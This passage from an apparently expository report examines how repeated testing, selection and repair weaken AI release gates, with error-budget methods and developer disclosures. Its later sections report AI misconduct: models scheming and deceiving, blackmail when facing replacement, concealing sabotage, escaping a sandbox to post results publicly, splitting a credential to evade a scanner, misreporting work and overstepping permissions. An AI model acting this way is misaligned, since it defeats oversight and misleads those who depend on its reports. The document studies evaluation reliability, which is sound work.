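odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

Training on the test can change both factors on the right. It usually brings the ratio closer to 1, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may also raise the odds before the test, because some models learn the behaviour that the test was meant to detect. In the original example, the odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a redrawn model that passes is aligned half the time. If training makes the test completely useless, the training has to produce aligned models more than half the time to do better than redrawing.

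The two methods are closer when training on the test weakens it less. Suppose this training raises the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 30%, but misaligned candidates become a third as likely to pass as aligned ones, instead of a ninth. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 3/7 × 3, or 9 to 7, so 56% of passes are aligned, slightly better than with redrawing. But a single attempt now releases a misaligned model 21% of the time instead of 9%, because far more candidates pass. A developer who will keep trying until something passes should therefore prefer training on the test. A regulator who allows only one attempt and wants few bad releases should prefer redrawing.

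Redrawing takes 5.6 candidates on average in the original example, and a developer may not be able to afford that many large training runs. If the developer can afford only one and will release the result whether or not it passes, the quality of the first candidate matters more than the quality of the test. The reply also recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training methods produce bad models. This is better than drawing repeatedly from a list that still contains those methods.

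Both sides accept the formula, so they disagree only about whether training on a given test mostly corrects models or mostly teaches them to hide their faults. Researchers have proposed training a model against one of several methods of detecting misalignment, then measuring how well the other methods still detect the bad behaviour that remains. Without such results, it is safer to keep some tests, and anything similar to them, out of training. Someone who trains on every available test has no independent way to find out whether the training worked.

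### Repairs guided by the failures

Suppose a repair corrects a share g of the misaligned candidates that failed the test and teaches a share d to pass while remaining misaligned. The rest are unchanged and have a 10% chance of passing a new version of the test. If d is 30%, g must be 37% for a pass to be as strong evidence of alignment as a pass by a newly drawn candidate. Even then, the repaired candidate passes 67% of the time, compared with 18% for a new draw. The chance of releasing a misaligned model on this attempt is therefore 33% after a repair and 9% after a new draw.

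For ordinary harmful responses, the commonest way to disguise a fault is to fit the test prompts. Take a model that always gives harmful responses to 7% of prompts, and suppose that a set of 200 includes 14 of them. The developer trains the model to refuse those 14, and the model then gives no harmful responses on the same set. The true harmful rate could still be almost anything up to 7%:

- If the model has learned to refuse only those 14 prompts, its harmful rate on new prompts is still about 7%.
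- If the repair also removes 29% of the failures on other prompts, the rate is just below 5%.
- If the repair removes 71% of them, the rate is 2%.

The model gets a perfect score on the old set whether the repair is useless or good, but testing it on a new random set can distinguish the two.

Once a developer has used prompts to choose or design a change, those prompts are development data, meaning data for building the model. The release decision needs certification data, which are prompts the developer has kept back for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues, writing on model upgrades, treat a repair after a failed gate as a new statistical attempt that requires new data or a sequential plan declared beforehand. The new prompts also have to differ enough from the old ones. If a test writer produces both sets from the same templates, a model whose repair works only on those templates will pass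 the new set too.

Scores on capability benchmarks show a related effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with the same training budget but different shares of conversations from Chatbot Arena users. When that share rose from none to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on other tasks improved little. The training data didn't include the test items, so the experiment shows the effect of training on similar material. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by a language model, so the gain doesn't carry over to the live leaderboard. That is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, which collects new prompts every day, but many safety evaluations are also fixed sets of a few hundred prompts scored by a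 language model.

### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on the test, by making many variants and keeping the one with the best score. That variant's score reflects both luck and how much better it really is than the others.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 16 private versions on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard for images, in addition to 27 on the main one. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. To estimate the advantage, the researchers simulated a family of variants with an average true score of 1,200 points. They give inconsistent figures for the gain from publishing only the best variant: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In another simulation, a company with a weaker family of models overtook one with a stronger family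 because the weaker company could pick from several variants, while the stronger one had to submit just one.

They also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputes the size of the effect. According to its reply, the simulation draws scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and that spread determines the result. In LMArena's own simulation, which used real votes and 50 identical variants, the best variant gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. LMArena also notes that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between variants.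 It argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive.

LMArena is right about the identical copies, because a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise when the margins of error are about 21 points either way. Noise of that size still matters when a company can choose from many scores. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points above its true value on average. That is more than LMArena's estimate, probably because those copies had fewer votes, but much less than 100 points. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about twice what noise alone would typically produce, so part of it is probably real.

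The distinction between quality and luck also matters at a release gate. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates on 200 prompts each, and half have a true harmful rate of 3% and half 7%. The candidate with the lowest count almost always has the 3% rate, so the selection has found a better model. But the lowest count averages only 2.6 harmful responses, an observed rate of 1.3%, which is less than half the true rate. If all 20 candidates had a true rate of 7%, at least one would still pass the plain gate 97% of the time, by luck alone. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, searching through 100 unacceptable candidates on the same certification data led to the release of one of them 97.5% of the time.

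Pollanen's figures for the reliability of a pass don't cover this case either, because they apply to a candidate chosen at random before testing, not one the developer picks afterwards from those that passed.

### Correcting the winner's score

Economists call this overestimate the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Two recent papers measure it for language models and try to remove it.

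Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study developers who tune the instructions given to a fixed model by trying many versions on a benchmark. They distinguish the score of the version that happened to win from the score to expect on new questions if someone reran the whole tuning procedure and deployed the result. The second score is the one that matters to people who will use the model.

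The SIREN method begins after tuning has ended. It freezes the shortlist of versions and randomly splits a separate pool of questions into two halves. It uses one half to give each version a weight that rises with its score, then calculates the weighted average score on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. To measure uncertainty, it randomly reweights the questions instead of repeating the expensive tuning.

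The researchers tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven openly available models, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets. They compared each reported score with a reference value calculated from 100,000 random splits. The winner's score on the data used to select it was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. On whether tuning had improved on the default instructions, the winner's score gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN in 167.

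These comparisons favour SIREN because the reference value reflects SIREN's own weighting rule. Under that rule, a version that scores 40% gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to the average quality of the shortlist. A developer who deploys the best version can reasonably expect to beat that average. The researchers acknowledge that some of the measured gap comes from the difference between rules, and they separately compare each method with its own target.

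Another method in the same experiment is a better guide to the luck alone. It picks the winner on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over ten splits. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the full pool. Some of that difference arises because choosing on only half the questions gives a slightly worse winner, so luck probably accounts for less than one point. SIREN's guarantees also apply only to the frozen shortlist, after the search is over.

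Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct whole leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the benchmark's tasks, rank all the models again, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full set. They then scale this excess down to match the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified (500 programming tasks), the two leaders out of 173 models had tied at 79.2%, and the method lowered both by 0.9 points. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than that correction. The method put 13 models in the leading group because it couldn't reliably separate them.

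Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check it, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half the tasks and scored the winners on the other half. The average error in the top score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Neither method is a release gate, because both correct an estimate, while a gate has to limit how often an unacceptable model passes. They correct for luck in the choice of questions, but they can't detect whether a developer trained the model on those questions. The simplest protection at a gate is to separate choosing a model from testing it. A developer can compare any number of variants on development data, fix its choice, and then test that model on new prompts. The final test counts as a single attempt, however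 many variants the developer compared.

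## An error budget for successive candidates

A 5% error budget for each candidate limits that candidate's chance of a false pass, but the chance of at least one false pass grows with every new candidate. Dividing one error budget across the whole series limits this total chance, much as trial designers divide one budget across several analyses of the same trial.

### Spending the budget over attempts

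The developer doesn't have to know the number of attempts in advance, because an endless list of shares can still add up to 5%. One rule gives attempt t the share

α_t = 0.05 / [t(t + 1)],

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. Each share equals 0.05/t − 0.05/(t + 1), so the first T shares add up to 0.05 − 0.05/(T + 1), which never reaches 5%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that the gate ever passes an unacceptable candidate therefore stays below 5%, however many candidates the developer submits. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate and the method alpha-spending. The method works however the tests depend on one another, as *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes.

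The developer may use everything learned from earlier failures to design the next candidate, as long as each attempt uses fresh prompts. An unacceptable candidate's chance of passing is then at most α_t, whatever happened in earlier attempts.

The simplest test allows no harmful responses. A model with a 5% harmful rate gives n harmless responses in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, so attempt t needs enough prompts to bring that probability down to α_t. A single test with the whole 5% error budget needs 59 prompts.

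| Attempt | Share of the budget | Responses needed if none is harmful | Harmful responses allowed in 1,000 | 2% candidate passes the test of 1,000 | 3% candidate passes the test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 | 36 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 94 | 33 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 125 | 30 | 98.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 | 28 | 96.7% | 40% |

*Requirements at the 5% gate under the rule 0.05/[t(t + 1)], with fresh prompts at every attempt.*

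The number of clean responses needed to pass grows slowly, by about 27 each time the number of attempts doubles. But a test that allows no failures suits only very safe models. A candidate with a 2% harmful rate has a 23% chance of getting through 72 prompts without a harmful response, and a 5% chance of getting through 151. With 1,000 prompts and the limits in the table, the same candidate nearly always passes, even at the tenth attempt. A developer who uses the betting test can apply the same rule by raising the winnings needed to pass from $20 to $40 at the first attempt and $2,200 at the tenth.

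If the developer commits to a maximum number of attempts, equal shares are simpler. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5% and needs 104 clean responses, which is more than the open-ended rule requires for the first two attempts and fewer from the third onwards. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), on trials that keep adding new treatments, points out that equal shares require the maximum to be known from the start.

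### What counts as an attempt

The arithmetic is useless if the developer can choose which attempts to count. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives precise rules for AI systems that modify themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and uses the same spending rule to limit the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement.

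In their protocol, the developer first freezes the candidate, the scoring method and the sampling rule. The developer then records the attempt and reserves its share of the error budget before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted attempts use up their shares, and restarting the software must not reset the count. Screening on development data does not use any of the budget.

They ran the protocol on an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions with different learning rates and picked the best one on development images. They then compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate and passed at the 2.5% level. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images but was 0.02 points worse in the confirmation test, so the current model stayed in place. One run with two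 attempts shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it can't measure an error rate. They acknowledge that an ordinary 5% test would also have rejected the second candidate.

A developer could still evade the limit by declaring a new series. If every model generation starts with a fresh 5%, the chance of at least one false pass over ten generations can reach 40%. A regulator could allow this deliberately, for example by granting one budget a year, but then the 5% is a yearly risk. The budget also limits only false passes caused by sampling luck. A model that has learned to hide its faults from the test will pass however small its share of the budget is.

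### Comparing an upgrade with the current model

Many releases are upgrades, so the developer can ask whether the new model is worse than the old one. An upgrade can raise the average score but lower the score for one language or task. In their paper on certifying model upgrades, Zhang and colleagues therefore require a candidate to pass the comparison with the old model in every group of users or tasks that the developer defined beforehand.

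Their procedure has three parts:

- The developer uses development data to build and compare candidates, set the tolerated loss in each group and choose one candidate, which is then frozen.
- The developer scores the candidate and the current model on the same certification data. The candidate passes if, in every group, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in score is above the tolerated loss. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.
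- If the candidate fails in any group, the developer keeps the current model, and the attempt is over.

Because the candidate has to pass in every group, each group's test can use the full 5% error budget, as with a gate that tests several mixes of prompts. But adding groups makes it harder for acceptable candidates to pass. In a simulation with 512 examples per group, an acceptable candidate passed 96% of the time with one group, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per group, it passed essentially every time.

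Another simulation included a candidate whose loss in one of 32 groups exceeded the tolerance by a tenth. The "no significant harm found" rule released this candidate 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test.

In their simulated search through 100 unacceptable candidates, giving each a hundredth of the error budget reduced the rate of harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%. Two other methods kept the rate within 5%. One was to pick a single candidate using separate development data and test only that one. The other was to fix the order of the candidates beforehand, test each at the full 5% and stop at the first failure, so it doesn't help a developer whose candidate has just failed.

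In a test on real data, these rules blocked updates that kept the old model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then trained it further on only the digits 0 to 4, which lowered its overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They searched for blends of the old and new networks that kept the old accuracy and found some at about 94.9%, but the gate refused the chosen blend in all five runs. They then trained on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%, and proposed blends of that network with the old one, but the gate refused all of those too.

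There were only about 36 certification images per digit, and the tolerated loss was 3 points. The statistical bound assumed nothing about the scores beyond their range, so 36 images left a 41-point margin of uncertainty. To pass, a candidate would have had to beat the old network by about 38 points on a digit the old one already read correctly more than 90% of the time. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would have taken roughly 6,658 images per digit.

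A sharper test would need far fewer images. If a candidate has lost 3 points or more on a digit, at least 3% of that digit's images must be ones that it misreads and the old network read correctly. The chance that 99 random images include no such error is less than 5%, so a candidate that made none on 99 images could pass. Even this test would refuse every candidate if only 36 images were available, because a candidate with a 3-point loss would show no new errors a third of the time. The refusals therefore came partly from a crude bound and partly from a shortage of data. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their method can certify upgrades of large language models at a realistic cost.

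### How successive approvals let quality drift

Small losses add up when a developer tolerates them at every upgrade. If each upgrade may raise the harmful rate by one percentage point, a model can go from 2% to 5% in three approved upgrades. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep, which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the latest approved one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They simulated diagnostic models scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved at least one. In one simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse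 on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looked acceptable compared with the model before it, but the models steadily got worse.

| Approval policy | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
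| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

*Averages over 50 simulated series of 200 rounds.*

Comparing only with the original stops the drift here but doesn't protect later gains. In a second simulation, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original-only policy approved 43 versions and ended at 74.9% on both measures, while the policy of comparing with every approved version ended at 79.9%.

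A fixed limit, such as a 5% harmful rate, prevents unlimited drift, because a candidate above the limit has only a small chance of passing. But the rate can still climb from 1% to just under 5% over several releases, with every release passing honestly. To avoid this, a developer can also compare each candidate with the safest earlier release. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference or limiting the total tolerated loss.

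### Systems that never stop changing

Some AI systems change so often that their updates have no natural end. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) apply a shrinking error budget to AI agents that analyse data and make statistical decisions, such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. They aim to keep the agent's rate of false findings at or below 5% through any number of updates.

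Whenever a developer proposes an update, the validator freezes the new version and simulates fresh datasets in which the correct answer is "no finding". It then calculates an upper bound on how often the new version reports a finding anyway. The update goes into use only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. Each update's share of the error budget falls with the square of the update number, so the confidence required rises with each update. Over the agent's lifetime, the probability of approving any version with a false-finding rate above 4.52% is at most 0.5%. Any single decision has at most a 5% chance of a false finding, since 4.52% plus 0.5% of the remaining 95.48% is just under 5%.

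Sun and colleagues explain why the datasets must be new. A developer who can see a stored test set could build an update that copies a trusted method's decisions on every stored case and reports a finding on everything else. The update would get a perfect validation result but be wrong on every new case that contains no finding.

They tested the method on two agents, one for drug equivalence studies and one for online product experiments. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed an update in each of ten rounds. They ran this process 20 times for each method. With no validation, the false-finding rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the product agent. A fixed benchmark approved versions with rates above 5% in 4 of 20 runs for the drug agent and in none for the product agent. The shrinking budget approved no version above 4.52% for either agent.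 The agents it approved had 82% and 96% as much power to detect real effects as those of a developer who knew every version's true error rate.

In one run, Claude proposed checking a product experiment every day, which raised the false-finding rate to 17%. After the validator rejected this update, Claude proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold on the last day. Medical statisticians had developed much the same design for clinical trials decades earlier.

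This protection depends on simulated cases with known answers. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Approved versions of the drug agent exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, though never by more than 0.8 percentage points. For a safety evaluation, the closest equivalent would be software that generates new harmful requests on demand, and a pass would apply only to the kinds of requests it generates.

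### Whether strict budgets refuse too many safe models

The main objection to an error budget over attempts is that almost every later candidate fails, because each test's share of the budget shrinks towards zero. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes this problem, which statisticians call alpha-death. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) prove a related result for normally distributed test scores. If the tests stay the same size and the shares shrink in this way, the expected number of good candidates that ever pass is finite, even if the series never ends.

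The effect appears early when the tests are small. With 200 fresh prompts per attempt, the spending rule allows 3 harmful responses at the first attempt, 2 at the second and 1 at the fifth. A candidate that gives harmful responses 2% of the time has a 43% chance of passing at the first attempt, 24% at the second and 9% at the fifth. The rule may also seem unfair to developers who fix faults, because the repaired model faces a stricter test than the faulty one did.

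Wu and colleagues used simulations to measure how a stricter error budget affects the chance of approving real improvements. For one kind of small improvement, their test had a 28.7% chance of approval with the full 5% budget, but only 4.6% with the budget left at the tenth attempt. No test using the same 512 observations could exceed 14.6% with that smaller budget, so the stricter budget accounts for only part of the drop. Across four settings, the spending rule reduced the share of series with a false approval from between 3.4% and 4.0% to 0.2% or less, but it also missed some useful changes. Nearly all the false approvals it prevented were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. False approvals matter more at a release gate, because a false pass there always releases an unacceptable model.

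Developers have three main answers to the objection. One is to use more fresh data. A 3% candidate has an 88% chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test at the first attempt, and needs about 2,100 prompts to have the same chance at the tenth. Doubling the test for a tenth attempt is a modest expense if prompts are cheap, but it may not be if experts have to grade each response.

Improving the candidate often takes fewer resources than running a larger test. Suppose a candidate with a 3% failure rate fails the first test of 1,000 prompts. If the developer resubmits a model that is no safer, it has a 75% chance of passing the second test, compared with 88% on the first. If the developer repairs the model and brings the rate down to 2%, the chance is 99.8%. The error budget therefore lowers the chance of passing much more for an unimproved model than for a repaired one. Screening on development data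 uses none of the budget and can show whether the repair worked.

The last answer is to keep the old model, which makes a refusal less disruptive because users keep their existing service. This works only if the old model is acceptable. A developer releasing its first model has no old one to keep, and if someone has found a serious fault in the current model, keeping it may do more harm than releasing an imperfect fix. An emergency rule could cover that case, with conditions written before testing starts.

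Statisticians have also looked for rules that waste less of the error budget. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) gives a version of alpha-spending that is never stricter than the plain version and sometimes more lenient. In one form, every candidate gets the full 5% test until the first failure, after which no candidate can pass. Such rules give developers more leeway when their candidates pass, so they don't help after a failure. Feng and colleagues instead let the manufacturer regain used budget after a set period, 15 rounds in their simulations. They concede that no automatic policy can limit errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates, and suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years. For a release gate, a periodic review seems better than restoring the budget automatically, because someone has to decide openly to accept more risk.

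### When the prompts cannot be replaced

Fresh prompts are sometimes unavailable because experts have to write and check each one, or because the prompts come from a small number of real incidents. A developer can then reuse a test set safely only by learning very little from it. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies a procedure in which the developer learns only whether each candidate passed.

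With so little information, the developer's choices form a tree, with one first candidate and two possible second ones, depending on whether the first passed. Ten attempts give 1,023 possible candidates in all. None of them depends on the details of the test set, so dividing the 5% equally among them limits the chance of any false pass. Each candidate would then need 194 harmless responses in a row to pass.

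A release gate that stops at the first pass needs a much smaller correction. The developer reaches the fifth attempt only by failing the first four, so the tree has a single branch and ten attempts involve only ten candidates. The developer can then use the ordinary shares, 0.05/[t(t + 1)], on the same prompts every time. This no longer works once the developer learns more than whether a candidate passed. If the gate allows 36 harmful responses in 1,000 and the developer also sees the count, a candidate can fail with any of 964 counts, each of which could lead to a different second candidate.

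Showing developers only pass or fail isn't enough if each test still uses the full error budget. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who made 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible and tested them all on the same 100 cases. The developer saw only pass or fail, and each test used the full 10% budget. The procedure approved at least one inferior model 75% of the time. Its results indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, but accuracy had fallen by 0.025 on average. Every procedure that divided the budget among the tests kept that error rate at 10%.

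They also let developers who go on updating after a pass get more updates approved. In a simulation of 15 tests in which most updates were real improvements, splitting the error budget equally among the tests led to two approvals on average. Passing the share of each approved update on to later tests raised this to 4.5, and also allowing for the similarity between successive models raised it to between 5 and 5.5. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), by Sun's group, reports a similar result for AI agents that reuse their own benchmarks. Its method reduced the proportion of approved changes that weren't real improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

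A developer with a large fixed pool of prompts can instead draw a new random sample from it for each attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that this test is valid even if some prompts come up again, but only for the model's performance on that pool. Suppose the pool has 20,000 prompts and each attempt draws 1,000. A developer who reads the failures and trains the model to refuse those prompts will have seen about 40% of the pool after ten attempts. The model's harmful rate on the pool could then fall from 7% to 4.2%, below the limit, while its rate on all other prompts stayed at 7%.

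If a prompt set can't be replaced, the safest arrangement is therefore for someone outside the development team to hold the prompts, run each candidate, and report only pass or fail. The developer uses other prompts to look for faults. If anyone on the team sees a failed response, the set becomes development data.

Even a well-guarded prompt set can be used for only a limited number of attempts. With 200 prompts, the spending rule allows no harmful responses from the eleventh attempt onwards, so a candidate with a 2% harmful rate then passes less than 2% of the time. From the 38th attempt, a candidate fails even if it gives no harmful responses.

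## What developers disclose about repeated testing

Error budgets and fresh prompts limit false passes only if developers use them, and outsiders can tell whether they do only from what developers publish. To estimate the chance of a false pass, a reader needs the pass mark, the number of attempts, the results of the candidates that failed, and whether the developer had already used the test prompts to build the model. Some of this information came out in 2025, during an argument about Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.

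### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released the model with a system card, a public report on its tests. The card included an alignment assessment, which looked for deception, hidden goals, sabotage and similar behaviour. One critic noticed that the company had run the same evaluations on many snapshots (versions of the model saved during training) and had used the results to guide further training. The critic inferred that the company's unstated rule was to continue until a snapshot passed enough evaluations and then release it.

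Under such a rule the released snapshot is certain to pass, so its pass is weak evidence of safety. It may have learned to behave well only in the tested cases, or it may have passed by luck and share the other snapshots' tendency to fail similar tests that were not used to select it. The critic pointed to the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which had tested an early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to deploy it even internally because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo did not test the released version, though Anthropic said it expected that version to do better. Apollo's finding therefore does not establish whether the released version had the same problem.

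Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. One said that the critic had misdescribed the process, because the team mostly searched for new prompts that would make the model behave badly and relied little on fixed test sets. The co-author added that the team had documented some behaviours without trying hard to remove them, such as the model sometimes resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario where it faced replacement. The team didn't understand why the model did this, and it considered training on similar scenarios an unacceptably narrow patch. The co-author first said that the team also hadn't tried hard to remove the model's habit of taking drastic action on its own initiative, but retracted this because there had been some mitigation. Overall, the co-author thought the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment.

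The same co-author conceded that searching for new prompts only delays the problem, since a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its best attackers find nothing. The co-author also conceded that the critic's description was accurate for what they called mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. A gate with 200 harmful prompts measures that kind of behaviour, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies most directly there.

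The other co-author said the team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. If the team had used a lot of information from an evaluation in training, it gave that evaluation less weight and looked at others instead. But it did not strictly separate training from testing, and it did not deliberately hold any evaluation back until the end. This co-author considered the precautions sufficient. Giving less weight to an evaluation used in training is sensible, but nobody outside the team can tell how much less weight it received, and a rule that ends testing when the team is satisfied is still optional stopping.

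This co-author also made a good argument for testing many snapshots. A deceptive model would probably slip up at some point in its development, so frequent tests are more likely to catch it. If each snapshot test independently had a 20% chance of exposing such a model, testing ten snapshots would expose it 89% of the time, compared with 20% for testing only the final version. The gain disappears if the developer treats each slip as a fault in that snapshot alone, trains the model further and counts only the last result.

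Both co-authors said that Anthropic had not offered the assessment as proof of safety. One of them thought the main reason for releasing Claude Opus 4 was that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. On this account, the criticism is weaker for that model because the alignment tests did not decide its release. The assessment has since taken on a larger role. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without the company's knowledge, and the alignment assessment is one of four supports for that claim. Once the assessment is used as evidence of safety, it matters how often the company adjusted its models in response to it.

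The critic wanted Anthropic to hold back some evaluations and run them only on the final snapshot, as a release gate. The critic also saw that after a failure the developer will fix the model, and the held-back test will then have guided development. An error budget with new prompts for each attempt deals with this, but only if someone counts the attempts.

### Anthropic's system cards in 2026

Anthropic discloses that it still tests many snapshots. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it checked for catastrophic-risk abilities in several snapshots with full safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. In tests where the model worked as an agent, it sampled each snapshot more than once.

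In the abstract of the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that the model was better than its predecessor at concealing sabotage and more inclined to overstep when operating a computer. Anthropic judged neither change large enough to affect its deployment assessment, but doesn't say there how large a change would have been enough, so a reader can't tell whether the model passed easily or narrowly.

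Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, summarises many results as comparisons with earlier models. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single prompts slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, its responses about biological weapons improved, but those about surveillance and influence operations got worse. When working as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. These poor results are some evidence against heavy selection, because a company that reran or tuned its tests until every score looked good would have had none to report. The evidence is weak, because a score can get worse and still clear a limit that readers don't know.

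The summary also describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as "within the margin of error". This has the same weakness as the "no significant harm found" rule. If each model had answered 200 prompts, an observed rise in harmful responses from 2% to 5% would fall within the margin of about 3.6 points.

### OpenAI's repairs and retests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of failure, repair and retesting. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and while employees were using it on a limited basis, it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. In one case it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software barrier around it, and then posted them on the public code site GitHub. In another it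 split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Adding tests after an incident makes a gate stricter, so this part of the cycle can't produce false passes by luck. OpenAI also reports that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use.

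The retest of the safeguards is harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI warns in a footnote that replaying a run does not always reproduce the misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

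This kind of randomness can make an unchanged safeguard look better. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching any bad action, and a developer collects 20 that it missed. Replaying those 20 with the same monitor would catch about 10, which looks like an improvement from none to half. A fair comparison would also replay the old safeguards on the same tasks. OpenAI had better evidence from new situations, having seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, although this depends on its monitoring being good enough to notice one.

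OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, announces a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. Testing before internal use, and not just before public release, makes sense when a model can do damage inside the company. The overview doesn't give a pass mark or the number of attempts Astra needed.

OpenAI disclosed that it checked Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking models. The old jailbreaks can show that known weaknesses remain fixed. But testers found many of those jailbreaks by attacking earlier models, which gives a newer model an advantage against them, so only the new attacks resemble certification data.

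Some of Astra's gains are too large to be luck from rerunning tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognises the trap can also produce a gap like that. In one measure, Astra said it suspected it was being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. More runs of the same test would not settle whether Astra's behaviour improved or it recognised the trap.

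### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds.

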